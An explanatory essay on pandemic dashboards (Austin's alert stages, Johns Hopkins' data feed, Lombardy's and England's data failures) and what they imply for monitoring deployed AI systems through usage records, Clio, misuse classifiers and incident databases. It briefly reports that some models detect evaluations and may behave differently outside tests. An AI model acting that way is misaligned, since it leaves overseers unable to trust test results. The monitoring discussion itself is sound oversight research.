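# Pandemic dashboards as decision support, and what they suggest for monitoring deployed AI systems

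## What a pandemic dashboard does, and what one for AI systems would be

A pandemic dashboard is a regularly updated display of selected indicators about an outbreak, together with the data system that feeds it. An indicator is a number calculated from raw data and tracked over time, such as the seven-day average of hospital admissions. Almost every country built a dashboard during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Arleo, Borgo and colleagues (2025) note in *Reflections on the Use of Dashboards in the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Universities, newspapers and cities built many more. Some governments also set a fixed limit for an indicator, and exceeding it triggered restrictions. The companies that supply AI systems and the authorities that oversee them now have a related problem. They need to find out what these systems do once people are using them, and to find out early enough to respond.

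### Five steps

A dashboard consists of a visible screen and a sequence of five steps behind it: gathering data, checking them, correcting them, comparing them with a threshold, and acting on the result.

Gathering is part of what public health calls surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of data on disease to act on it. Checking means looking for values that are missing, duplicated or impossible. An official at a German state health authority told Arleo and colleagues that "one day we had minus deaths" because a country had changed its criteria for a COVID-19 death, and that the phone rang all day. Checking can also include source authentication, which establishes who sent a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the data is true or complete.

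Data that pass every check can still mislead, so a separate step corrects them. One common distortion is reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data. On 1 February 2021, Austin, Texas, reported almost 6,000 cases that were up to several months old, and anyone who read that day's figure as new infections would have seen a surge that never happened. Delay also leaves recent counts incomplete, so a nowcast estimates the present count by allowing for reports that have yet to arrive. Another correction divides the count by exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of people, miles or conversations.

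A threshold is a preset value of an indicator that triggers an alert or an action, such as warning the public, opening an extra hospital ward or closing restaurants.

### One number in Austin

Austin is a good example of the whole chain because the people who ran it published how it worked. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the data and the forecasts. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the thresholds. The city's mayor co-wrote both papers, so they are insiders' accounts.

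Suppose a resident catches the virus on 1 December 2020. On average, symptoms start 5.2 days after infection and hospital admission follows 5.9 days later, so the resident enters the count around 12 December. The hospital may not yet know that this patient has COVID-19, and Austin's hospitals occasionally revised earlier figures when confirmation came late. The city then averages daily admissions over seven days. Seven extra patients on a single day raise the average by one, which keeps a one-day spike from looking like a new wave.

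Admissions were the most useful indicator, even though cases are closer to infection and deaths count the worst outcome. Fox and colleagues compared the three by how well each predicted the number of patients in intensive care. Admissions had a correlation of 0.94 with that number six days later. The correlation for confirmed cases was 0.68 at five days, partly because case counts rose and fell with the amount of testing. Deaths trailed the other measures by several weeks.

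From May 2020 the city showed the average and the thresholds for its alert stages on a public dashboard. In an analysis that started from October 2020, Yang and colleagues calculated that averages above 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day should move Austin into its yellow, orange and red stages. They assumed 331 intensive care beds for COVID-19 patients. That same month the hospitals cut their estimate to 200 because they were short of staff and had more patients with other illnesses, and the task force concluded that the orange and red triggers should be lowered. Under the revised triggers, the city moved to red on 23 December. In the model, the example measures for that stage are a shelter-in-place order, a mask mandate and a ban on gatherings.

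The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190 on 12 January 2021, twenty days after the alert and ten below capacity. The time between an alert and the harm it warns of is called lead time. Here it was long enough for the city to open an overflow site in a convention centre three days before the peak.

The state of Texas meanwhile applied a second threshold to the same hospitals. The Texas Department of State Health Services (DSHS) defined it in its *DSHS Letter to Collin County Judge* (2020) as seven consecutive days with COVID-19 patients above 15 percent of a region's total hospital capacity. Once a region met this threshold, businesses had to reduce their maximum occupancy from 75 to 50 percent, according to neighbouring Williamson County's *COVID-19 hospitalization rate anticipated to trigger rollback of capacity limits*. Austin's region met it in January, and the restrictions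 took effect on the 10th.

Yang and colleagues credit the move to red with preventing an overwhelming surge, "but just barely". The evidence for this is limited, because we can't observe what would have happened if Austin had stayed at orange, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not separate the effects of the various measures. It is safer to conclude that a metropolitan area of more than two million people ran the chain every day for over a year, and that officials changed the rules in response to the number.

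### Informing, advising and binding

Dashboards that look alike can differ completely in what they are used for. Many exist to inform the public. Johns Hopkins University put its world map of cases online on 22 January 2020, and the World Health Organization followed four days later. By mid-February the Johns Hopkins page had drawn 140 million views, according to *Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19* (Kamel Boulos and Geraghty, 2020). The two maps then differed by about 18,000 cases because the WHO counted only laboratory-confirmed infections, while Johns Hopkins also counted diagnoses from symptoms and chest scans. The difference was puzzling for readers at home, but nobody's restrictions depended on it.

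Other dashboards support officials, who can weigh the figures against everything else they know. In the German state of Lower Saxony, the public health agency sent the health ministry a daily report, which the ministry took into account in its decisions. Austin's task force similarly had three-week forecasts of hospital demand, although the public could see those too.

An alert system can also bind a government to act. The clearest case is Germany's "federal emergency brake" of April 2021. If a district's seven-day total exceeded 100 new infections per 100,000 inhabitants on three consecutive days, contact restrictions and a night curfew automatically took effect there two days later. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews* (2021), the rule relied on figures published by the Robert Koch Institute, the national public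 health agency. The court later upheld both measures. In *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021), it found that parliament had acted within its discretion in choosing the infection rate as the trigger and setting the threshold at 100.

Austin's stages fall between advice and obligation. The city published its thresholds and followed them, but it chose to wait until admissions were climbing to announce the lower ones, for fear of undermining public trust. Errors in the earlier steps can also do more harm in a binding system, where a mistake that would only confuse readers of a public map can put a district under a night curfew.

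### The integrated dashboard as an idea

The word "dashboard" comes from the instrument panel of a vehicle. Computerised dashboards grew out of the decision support systems of the 1970s and became a standard tool in executives' offices, as Cheng, Ip and colleagues (2011) recount in *Digital Dashboard Design Using Multiple Data Streams for Disease Surveillance*. They built a dashboard for influenza in Hong Kong that combined five sources: visits to two kinds of clinic, laboratory results, school absences and hospital admissions of young children. An algorithm condensed these into a single index of influenza activity between 0 and 1, and a separate page gave the public advice matched to the current level. They complained that researchers had worked hard on collecting and analysing data but had neglected getting the results to people who could use them.

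COVID-19 brought more ambitious versions. Akil, Eliza and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of COVID-19*, present CORONOSIS, a website that they describe as an "integrated real-time operational dashboard" and a decision support system. Most of the authors worked at the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology. Existing sites, they argued, mostly displayed current totals, and policy makers who wanted to know what drove the totals, or where they were heading, had to look elsewhere. CORONOSIS was to be a "one-stop" source with three kinds of content in one place:

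- case data: live counts of infections, deaths and recoveries by country
- social and environmental data: temperature, humidity, rainfall, national income, population density, literacy and hospital beds, with their correlations to the spread of the disease
- forecasts: projections from a model that sorts the population into susceptible, infected, recovered and dead, under different assumptions about lockdown and social distancing

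The live counts came from outside data feeds, which proved unreliable within months of the outbreak. Putting two data sets on one screen also does not make either informative about the other. Across 114 countries, the median correlation between temperature and daily new cases was 0.09, which Akil and colleagues themselves call negligible.

Still, there is a good argument for combining sources that measure the same thing in different ways. Some of the experts in *Respiratory virus surveillance in the post-pandemic era* (2026) favour deliberate redundancy, using overlapping clinical, laboratory, environmental and behavioural signals to confirm a trend, since any one of them might be misleading.

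### The same chain for AI systems

A dashboard for AI systems would need terms for what it counts and for who holds the data. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use contributed to harm, and an AI hazard is an event that could have led to harm. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, that is an incident if the patient falls ill and a hazard if the pharmacist catches the mistake. People define these terms differently, and each incident database applies its own criteria.

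The provider develops and supplies an AI model or system. The deployer uses it in a product or an organisation. For example, a bank is a deployer if it builds a customer assistant on a language model it has bought. Either the provider or the deployer may hold usage records, which are its own logs of what users asked and what the system did. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so much of its use happens where the provider cannot observe it.

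Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system's behaviour and effects after it has gone into use. The fullest recent survey of the practice comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, monitoring covers any type of measurement, continuous or not, of the system itself and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out wider economic and social trends. From three workshops and 87 papers they derived six categories, each with a guiding question:

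- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

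Austin could build its alert system around one number because its leaders had agreed on one danger, a shortage of hospital beds. The six questions have no common unit. For example, a service can run without interruption, and so pass the operational test, while criminals use it for fraud. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

The chain is easy to imagine for a single, well-defined harm. A provider might gather complaints about dangerous medical advice from its chatbot, check them against usage records, correct for complaints that arrive late, compare the result with a threshold, and switch off medical answers if the number passes it. The correction for exposure would matter a great deal. If complaints double from 10 to 20 a week while conversations grow from one million to three million, the rate falls from 10 per million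 to fewer than 7. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that a raw count of incidents mixes the true frequency of harm with the scale of use and people's readiness to report.

Providers test their models before release, but Rao and colleagues give several reasons why better tests cannot replace monitoring after release. Testers work in controlled settings that leave out most of the variety of real use. The same request can produce different outputs. A released model also runs alongside servers, filters and other tools, which together give attackers far more to target. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently outside tests.

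Scale alone is reason enough to monitor deployed AI systems. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, ten thousand test conversations have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, but a service with ten million conversations a day will produce it about ten times a day. Monitoring can't replace testing, because it finds a fault only after the fault has reached someone. Rao and colleagues want each to inform the other, with findings from real use shaping the next round of tests.

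One objection to applying the pandemic design to AI is that serious AI incidents are rare, so a count may stay at zero for months and then jump, without a gradual rise that a threshold could detect. In the record of self-driving-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues analysed, 57 percent of the months between July 2014 and February 2025 had none.

The other objection is that the people, companies and models involved can influence the data. Users can disguise misuse, companies can choose which failures to disclose, and a model that detects an evaluation may behave differently during it.

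## Gathering and checking pandemic data

Most of the work behind a pandemic dashboard was gathering and checking data. The best record of that work comes from Johns Hopkins University, whose team published its data, its list of sources and several accounts of what went wrong. Because the team had no legal power to demand figures, it took them wherever it could find them, and so it ran into nearly every kind of bad data.

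### How Johns Hopkins built its feed

On 21 January 2020, Ensheng Dong, a graduate student from China, told his supervisor, Lauren Gardner, that he had been tracking the new coronavirus. They decided to map the roughly 500 known cases, and the map went online the next morning (Barone, 2021, *What Happens When the World's Most Popular COVID-19 Dashboard Can't Get Data?*). Dong built it in an afternoon and evening by reusing earlier work on measles, according to Rasmussen-Torvik (2022, *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*).

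For the first ten days, people entered every number by hand. *An interactive web-based dashboard to track COVID-19 in real time* (Dong, Du and Gardner, 2020) describes two updates a day, morning and night. The main source was DXY, a website where members of the Chinese medical community added up reports from local media and government. According to Barone, Dong also read Chinese government sites. For other countries, he relied on news reports of local health officials' statements, because the same figures often took days to reach the official tally.

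On 1 February the team switched to semi-automatic collection, using a program that copied DXY's running totals every 15 minutes. DXY often lagged for places outside mainland China, so the team kept updating those figures by hand throughout the day. They looked for new cases on Twitter, in online news and in messages from the dashboard's readers, and confirmed the numbers with health authorities before entering them. The map showed the first cases in newly affected countries before the World Health Organization did, except for Australia, Hong Kong and Italy. The first cases in Hong Kong and Italy appeared on the map within hours of the WHO's report.

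Engineers from the university's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) had joined in late January, partly because of a call from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the oral history in Johns Hopkins APL's *‘We Had to Get This Right’*. The team was sharing its data through Google Sheets, but federal agencies could not download and use the data from there. On 4 February the engineers moved the data to GitHub, which stores files with their revision history. A server then ran scheduled tasks, each of which pulled data from its own sources and checked them for anomalies.

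Many of these tasks were scrapers, programs that extract figures from web pages meant for human readers. A scraper breaks when a page changes, which is most dangerous if it keeps running. For example, if a health department inserts a column for probable cases to the left of its column for deaths, a scraper that always reads the third column may start recording probable cases as deaths. The engineers therefore built their scrapers to "fail loudly", so that they stopped collecting data and alerted somebody when a page changed.

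By July 2020 the team was gathering reports from more than 3,500 locations and updating the map every hour. In a talk that October, *Tracking COVID-19 in Real-time*, Gardner (2020) put the number of sources at more than 400. About a year after the launch, the programs were collecting 18,000 raw data points every half hour and condensing them into hourly figures for roughly 4,000 locations.

With so many sources, some contradicted each other. Gardner named Texas, Britain and France as places where authoritative sources published different numbers, and the team wrote rules, which she called fusion logic, to reconcile them. Sources also reported at different hours, so the team ended its day at 04:00 GMT everywhere, which Gardner described as "the least bad chalk line". The choice of cut-off changes the totals. *Lessons Learned from CDC's Global COVID-19 Early Warning and Response Surveillance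 System* compares four global systems from early 2020. The CDC closed its day just before midnight Eastern Time, the WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) at five in the morning, and Johns Hopkins in the evening, so their totals for the same date could differ even if all four were correct.

Programs flagged anomalies, and people then reviewed them. In mid-April 2020 one source added three digits to the count for Okaloosa County, Florida, which multiplied its reported cases a thousandfold overnight. Comparing the count with the previous day's is enough to catch an error of that size. Other errors needed a person to interpret them. The software plotted cases without a location at zero degrees latitude and longitude, which looked like an outbreak in the Atlantic about 300 miles south of Ghana. When the team assigned infected cruise passengers to "United States",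 the software put a dot in the middle of the country, and residents of a Kansas town demanded an explanation. Gardner says in an interview in Esri's *GIS for Science* that even with automation, the system took daily work from around 20 people, and some of the data were still not machine-readable in March 2022.

The team also made its corrections public. The website listed changes in how each region collected its data, and the file history on GitHub let anyone see earlier versions of a number. For one Texas county, for example, JHU CSSE's *COVID-19 Data Repository* records that the headline total on the county's dashboard did not match the data behind it. The team used the underlying data, wrote that it did not know the reason for the difference, and asked the county about it. Barone describes the team's general rule as reporting only what health agencies and other reliable sources had published.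 This kept the figures traceable, but it limited what the team could do about an official figure that looked wrong, beyond asking the agency to fix it.

### One official channel in Germany

The Robert Koch Institute (RKI) built its dashboard on the same mapping software as Johns Hopkins, and politicians, journalists and the public used both, but the two drew on different sources. Arleo and colleagues point out that the RKI showed only data from Germany's official reporting system. In that system, doctors and laboratories report cases to the local health office, which passes them to the state authority, which passes them to the RKI. Johns Hopkins, especially at the start, took German figures from services such as Worldometer, which had gathered them from other websites, including those of local newspapers. Its source list for Germany names the RKI and the Berlin newspaper *Berliner Morgenpost*,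 which it used until March 2022.

An aggregator can pick up a district's figure as soon as the district posts it, whereas the RKI had to wait for the record to pass through the reporting chain. But the RKI worked from case records under a single national definition, and it could identify which office had sent them. This mattered more once the figures had legal force. The law behind the federal emergency brake could specify one number from one publisher, which would have been hard to defend if the number had come partly from a newspaper's website.

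When data comes through a single channel, such as health offices, a delay there delays every figure that depends on it, and nothing inside the system reveals the problem. An outside count helps, even a rougher one, provided it is independent. Two dashboards may agree only because they use the same data. *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States* calls Johns Hopkins an "aggregator of aggregators" because its American data came partly from two other collecting projects. One nationwide dashboard in that survey credited the CDC, the WHO, the *New York Times*, Johns Hopkins, another aggregator and various health agencies, without telling readers which source each chart used.

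### CORONOSIS and its borrowed feeds

CORONOSIS, the Bangladeshi dashboard, was further removed from the original reports than Johns Hopkins was. Akil and colleagues write that their data came from "diverse authenticated sources", some of which were institutions such as the WHO and the World Bank. But the dashboard got its live counts through public application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Most of these APIs passed on counts that others had collected.

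The designers sorted the data by how quickly they change:

- fast data, such as current infections, deaths and recoveries, went from the outside API through the team's server to the visitor's screen, without a stop in the database
- slow data, mainly the forecasts, went into the database every few days
- fixed data, such as a country's area and population, went into the database and stayed there

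It makes sense to store the slow-changing data and request the live counts for each visitor, because a country's area rarely changes and a stored count soon goes out of date. But this meant that the live data, which were the most likely to contain errors, could not be held and checked against the previous day's. A script saved a daily summary for each country, but only as a record. Stored data can also become outdated without anybody noticing. The team averaged temperature and humidity readings from 22 January to 1 April 2020 and used the averages in its later statistics, so about ten weeks of weather represented a country's climate.

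The team got its live counts from a Microsoft API until 22 April 2020, when it lost access for reasons it never learned. It then switched its server to another API. Around 28 April, the replacement began to return outdated global totals at times, so the team switched to a third API for those totals, which updated hourly and matched the Johns Hopkins website.

The second failure was more dangerous because a stale total looks the same as a fresh one, whereas a refused request leaves a visible blank. Checking the time of the last update would catch a stale total if the feed supplies an accurate time. The team also found that figures for some important countries went missing at random moments, and it filled those gaps from its saved summaries. The filled values would look current to visitors unless the page marked them as old. The engineers at Johns Hopkins had instead built their scrapers to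 fail with a visible error.

Better-known projects also depended on data collected by others. Our World in Data, a research website with widely read COVID-19 charts, took its daily counts from the ECDC for most of 2020. In November the ECDC announced that it would publish weekly from December, and Our World in Data (2020) switched to Johns Hopkins on 30 November. Johns Hopkins then faced the same problem with its own suppliers. By late September 2021, 36 US states had stopped reporting daily, and Florida, which the Delta variant had hit hard, published once a week. These suppliers were legitimate and most gave notice, but they had their own reasons to stop daily reporting and no obligation to the dashboards that used their data.

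### What checking catches

A checking program compares each new value with what earlier values, neighbouring places or related measures suggest it should be. Negative counts are the easiest to catch. Most dashboards calculated each day's figure by subtracting the previous day's running total from the new one. If a country has recorded 1,000 deaths by Monday, then changes its definition of a death from the disease, adds 10 new deaths and removes 30 that no longer qualify, Tuesday's figure is minus 20. Britain reported negative cases in spring 2021 after finding that thousands of people had received false positive results.

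A widened case definition is hard to spot because the resulting rise in cases looks like an outbreak. In February 2020, the Chinese province of Hubei began to count diagnoses made without a laboratory test and added nearly 15,000 cases in a day. Only people who knew about the new rule could tell that the jump came from the change in counting rather than a sudden surge in infections.

Backlogs look similar. In the summer of 2021 France revised its count of nursing home deaths, which it had not updated for six months. If the agency supplies the original dates, a checker can move each death to the right week. If it supplies only a new total, the whole revision lands on one day. (Estimating reports that have not arrived yet is a statistical problem, which belongs to the step of correction.)

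Daily counts in the United States also followed a seven-day cycle, since many offices and laboratories process fewer records at weekends. A rise from Sunday to Monday can therefore look like a new wave even when infections are not increasing. Comparing Monday with the previous Monday, or averaging over seven days, mostly solves this. Neither method works if the checker treats a day without a report as a day without cases, an easy mistake once states were publishing three times a week.

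Missing test counts do more lasting damage. If 500 people test positive out of 5,000, the share is 10 percent; if it is 500 out of 50,000, the share is 1 percent. An intensive care doctor whose dashboard shows only the 500 cannot tell which is the case and could draw the wrong conclusion. A clinician complained to Arleo and colleagues that charts of the incidence rate were misleading because the number of people tested was sometimes missing. Another interviewee explained that filling such gaps with typical values is risky because the missing records may differ from the rest. For example, a health office may have stopped sending test counts because it was overwhelmed. Even a complete count can combine different kinds of results. Some American jurisdictions included positive antibody tests, which detect a past infection, among their current cases.

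### Official systems in 2025 and 2026

The volume of health data has grown since then, and checking has had to change with it. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which curates health data for the whole United States, has three reviewers to check up to five million data points a day. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group first tried the usual method, which raises an alert for any value too far from its recent average. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to browsing the data by hand, guided by intuition and news reports. They missed important events, particularly in smaller regions.

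The group concluded that alerts gave reviewers too little information. An impossible value and a mildly odd one triggered the same alert, and on a day with few alerts, reviewers could not tell whether little unusual was happening or someone had set the limits wrongly. The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from expectation and lists the highest scores first. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the entries no longer seem worth checking. In a three-month trial, three reviewers worked 54 times as fast as with the old method. The sample was small and the people who built the system also ran the trial, but they had registered their evaluation plan beforehand, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

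People still check all of the system's output. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a sharp rise in hospital admissions. A program may classify it as an outbreak, while a reviewer knows that hospitals have just received new instructions on what to record. A program could take several days to adapt to such a change. Public health officials were also concerned about liability and did not want a program to make these judgements alone.

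State health departments have also automated parts of the work. The California Department of Public Health uses SaTScan, a program that searches for areas and periods with more cases than chance would explain. Before the pandemic, staff moved data by hand between several systems to run it, according to *CalCORVID* (2026), published by CSTE, the association of American state epidemiologists. Emergency funding paid for a data warehouse, automatic pipelines and scheduled scripts, and the results went to an internal dashboard that updated as new data came in. The epidemiologists who spoke to Arleo and colleagues still use dashboards, and one finds today's more reliable because they now include the data pipeline.

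### Hospitals and sewers

Hospital figures, which Austin used to set its alert stages, depend much less on who gets tested than case counts do, because people with severe pneumonia go to hospital whether or not a testing centre is open. They still need a precise definition, because a hospital that tests every patient on arrival will also count someone who came in with a broken leg and happened to be infected.

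Definitions matter even more when a dataset combines figures from many places. Some US states published the number of COVID-19 patients currently in hospital, and others the total admitted since the start of the pandemic. Johns Hopkins used whichever figure was higher for each state. It disclosed this in its repository notes, but a reader comparing two states might have been comparing current patients in one with total admissions in the other.

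Wastewater offers a more independent signal because it doesn't require anyone to book a test, see a doctor or fill in a form. Infected people shed fragments of the virus in their stool, often before they feel ill, and a laboratory can measure the concentration at a sewage plant. In *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics* (2020), Peccia and colleagues tested sewage sludge from the area of New Haven, Connecticut, for more than ten weeks in spring 2020. The concentration rose and fell with the local epidemic, one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. It ran six to eight days ahead of positive tests counted by reporting date, but only zero to two days ahead when they were counted by swab date, so most of the lead over case counts came from the delay between taking a swab and reporting the result.

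Despite this independence, a sewage sample does not count people. Infected people shed very different amounts of virus, rain dilutes the sample, and homes with septic tanks are not included. A sample can show that infections are rising in a city, but not how many people are ill or who they are. That is often enough to check reported cases. If they fall while the concentration of virus in the sewers rises, something is probably wrong with the reporting. The experts who recommended deliberate redundancy in respiratory virus surveillance had this kind of comparison in mind.

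### Lombardy's week under the wrong rules

In January 2021 Italy was sorting its regions into coloured zones, partly by their reproduction number. This is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an epidemic grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Lombardy, a region of about ten million people, had an estimate of about 1.4. On 17 January it entered the red zone, where non-essential shops had to close and people could leave home only for work, health or other necessities. Within a week the estimate fell below 1, and Lombardy left the red zone.

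The Italian National Institute of Health's *Lombardy* (2021), a press release of 23 January, blames the region's data. The institute calculated the number from people with symptoms, grouped by the day their symptoms began. If a record gave that date but left the severity of symptoms blank, the institute at first assumed that the person had symptoms. If the severity was still blank when the person recovered or died, the institute reclassified the case as one without symptoms and removed it from the calculation. Since the start of the epidemic, Lombardy had sent far more of these incomplete records than other regions, and it had recently marked many of these patients as recovered.

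To see why this inflated the estimate, suppose 1,000 people fall ill every week, and the region also sends 500 half-completed records each week for people who never had symptoms. All 1,500 count in the latest week. The 500 from an earlier week have recovered and dropped out of the count, leaving 1,000. The data therefore show growth of 50 percent although the epidemic is flat. The institute describes its rule as conservative, meant to avoid counting too many symptomatic cases, but the rule removed the wrongly counted cases from older weeks first.

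Lombardy's president, Attilio Fontana, said that the region had always sent correct data, and blamed the institute's algorithm. The institute replied that it had not changed the algorithm since April and that every other region had used it without trouble. It had pointed out the anomaly to Lombardy several times. It also sent each region its estimate every week in advance, on the understanding that "silence means assent", and Lombardy had never objected. On 20 January the region uploaded amended records, and the institute recalculated the number at the region's request.

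The institute is a party to the dispute, but its account is detailed and explains why the fault appeared only in Lombardy. The account does not fully clear the institute, which had noticed the anomaly and knew how its own rule treated blank fields, but still let the estimate inform a decision about ten million people. The check had found the problem, but nobody was required to resolve it before the estimate was used. A check that treats no response as approval also doesn't show whether anyone looked at the data.

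### The cases England lost

England's data, by contrast, showed too little disease. On 4 October 2020 Public Health England, then the national agency, announced that it had left 15,841 positive tests out of the daily figures for 25 September to 2 October. The agency had been loading laboratory results into spreadsheets in an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a file was full after about 1,400 cases, and the software dropped the rest. When the agency added the missing cases, the published daily count jumped from 12,872 on Saturday to 22,961 on Sunday.

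The people affected had received their test results. But contact tracers got their data from the same transfer, so for up to a week nobody called these people to ask whom they had met. As well as producing an embarrassing chart, the error probably led to deaths by delaying those calls.

Fetzer and Graeber (2021), in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, treated the accident as a natural experiment. The missing cases, around a fifth of all cases in that period, were spread very unevenly across England, so the researchers compared areas that had lost many with areas that had lost few, following both for six weeks. By their conservative estimate, prompt tracing was associated with 63 percent fewer subsequent infections and 66 percent fewer deaths than late tracing. An earlier version of the study estimated a total of more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500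 additional deaths.

These figures rest on the assumption that chance decided which areas lost more cases, or at least that those areas were not already heading for a steeper autumn wave. A row limit is about as close to chance as one can find in a real epidemic. The totals are less certain than the direction of the effect, because small errors in a comparison between areas grow when scaled up to a whole country.

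The incomplete English counts were plausible, unlike the thousandfold jump in Okaloosa County. Cases were rising quickly, and the missing records only made the rise look a little slower, so a check on the values would probably have missed the error. Comparing the number of records sent with the number received would have worked much better. If a laboratory sends 5,000 results and 1,400 arrive, the loss is obvious regardless of how case numbers are changing.

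### What authentication protected against

Johns Hopkins authenticated its sources manually by confirming numbers with health departments before entering them, which kept Twitter rumours off a map that governments were watching. A digital signature would authenticate a data feed by exposing forged reports and figures changed in transit. This protection is worth having for a public dashboard during a pandemic, when false claims are widespread.

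Signatures would have prevented none of the failures described here. Lombardy's records really came from Lombardy, and the English results came from the laboratories. Signatures on the English files would have been valid, because the loss happened after the files arrived. CORONOSIS lost access to its first API even though there was no doubt that Microsoft ran it. The stale totals a few days later may well have been correct when they were first published. A signature also doesn't show whether the sender has left something out, by mistake or on purpose.

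Most of the checks that would have helped are routine. A dashboard can compare the number of records sent with the number received, reject a feed whose last update is too old, and withhold an estimate while a known anomaly is unresolved. Someone needs the authority to withhold the estimate, and in Lombardy doing so would have meant delaying a decision on restrictions while the virus was spreading. An independent source such as wastewater data can then show whether a count that passed all the checks still matches what is happening in the city.

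## What can be observed about AI systems in use

Austin could base its alert stages on hospital admissions because hospitals were already recording them. AI services also produce records as they run, often including the full text of every conversation. Those records belong to the companies that supply and use the systems, so everyone else has to rely on news stories, legally required reports, outside tests and signs of harm in other statistics.

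### Usage records and Clio

Usage records can show which tools an agent used, as well as the text of conversations. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching the web, editing files and running programs. These records exist within seconds, sooner than any pandemic data.

Several companies may hold parts of the same record. When a learner practised Spanish with Duolingo Max, an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4, Duolingo received the messages and OpenAI processed them to run the model. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that customers often expect privacy from the company hosting the model. This limits the host's freedom to examine the messages it processes, although it may still analyse anonymised data for safety.

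No team could read the millions of messages that arrive each day, and many of them contain medical, personal or business secrets. Anthropic built a system called Clio to summarise them without having staff read the conversations, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). Suppose someone asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to improve an application for a nursing job. Clio works in four steps:

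1. A model writes a short description of the conversation and leaves out private details. Software also notes simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions whose numbers are close together. The nursing application joins other requests for help with job applications.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
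4. The system arranges thousands of narrow groups under a few dozen broad topics, which an analyst can explore on a map and colour by size or growth.

Clio also discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts, and another model deletes summaries that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to cover a business with 15 employees. When they audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information left in the final groups.

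To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a provider could publish a new summary every day, as health departments did with hospital admissions, so the obstacles are mostly commercial and legal. For example, the researchers note that competitors can identify a company's customers from usage data.

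The privacy rules also remove detail that a safety dashboard would need. Suppose the minimum group size is 50 conversations, and 30 people ask about the same dangerous combination of two medicines after a chatbot recommended it. Clio would drop the group or merge it into a larger one about medicines in general. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal the problem but also make the 30 people easier to identify. Some risk remains even with these protections, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information can leak from such summaries.

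Anthropic handles this conflict by running Clio differently for safety investigations, with the minimum group size and the final privacy check switched off. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts. In one such run, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but together they revealed a network producing spam, which Anthropic banned. After Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, staff also used Clio to look for kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for.

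The public sees only the version without the detail, and only when Anthropic chooses to publish it. The published study covered a million conversations from individual subscribers and free users. It left out business customers, including those who connect their own software to the model, which is a serious omission for anyone interested in agents or in hospitals and banks that build on Claude. Clio analyses only conversations, so it can't show whether somebody took the advice or what happened next. Because it identifies patterns across many conversations, it will miss a single case of extreme misuse.

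### Published figures on distress and misuse

Providers sometimes publish figures from their own records. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Outside sources could not have produced this figure, because most of those people never appeared in a news story or police file. The figure measures distress among users, but not whether ChatGPT eased or worsened it.

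Figures on misuse depend heavily on the software that detects it. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that label conversations as harmful or harmless, and Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for their mistakes. The classifiers flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. If Anthropic improved the classifiers, its count of harmful conversations could rise or fall sharply even if users behaved the same way, much as COVID-19 case counts changed with the amount of testing.

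Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies how many requests they refuse and how many accounts they close, but they see two drawbacks. A company that must report the misuse it finds has a reason to look less carefully, and details of what it catches can help attackers avoid detection. A drop in closed accounts, say from 10,000 to 8,000, is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also discloses how it searched.

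### Incident databases built from news

The best-known public source is the AI Incident Database (AIID), to which anyone can submit a report. It groups the reports about each event into one numbered incident. According to Abraham and colleagues, it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. By September 2026, the numbering on the AIID's front page had reached 1,697 for incidents and 7,977 for reports.

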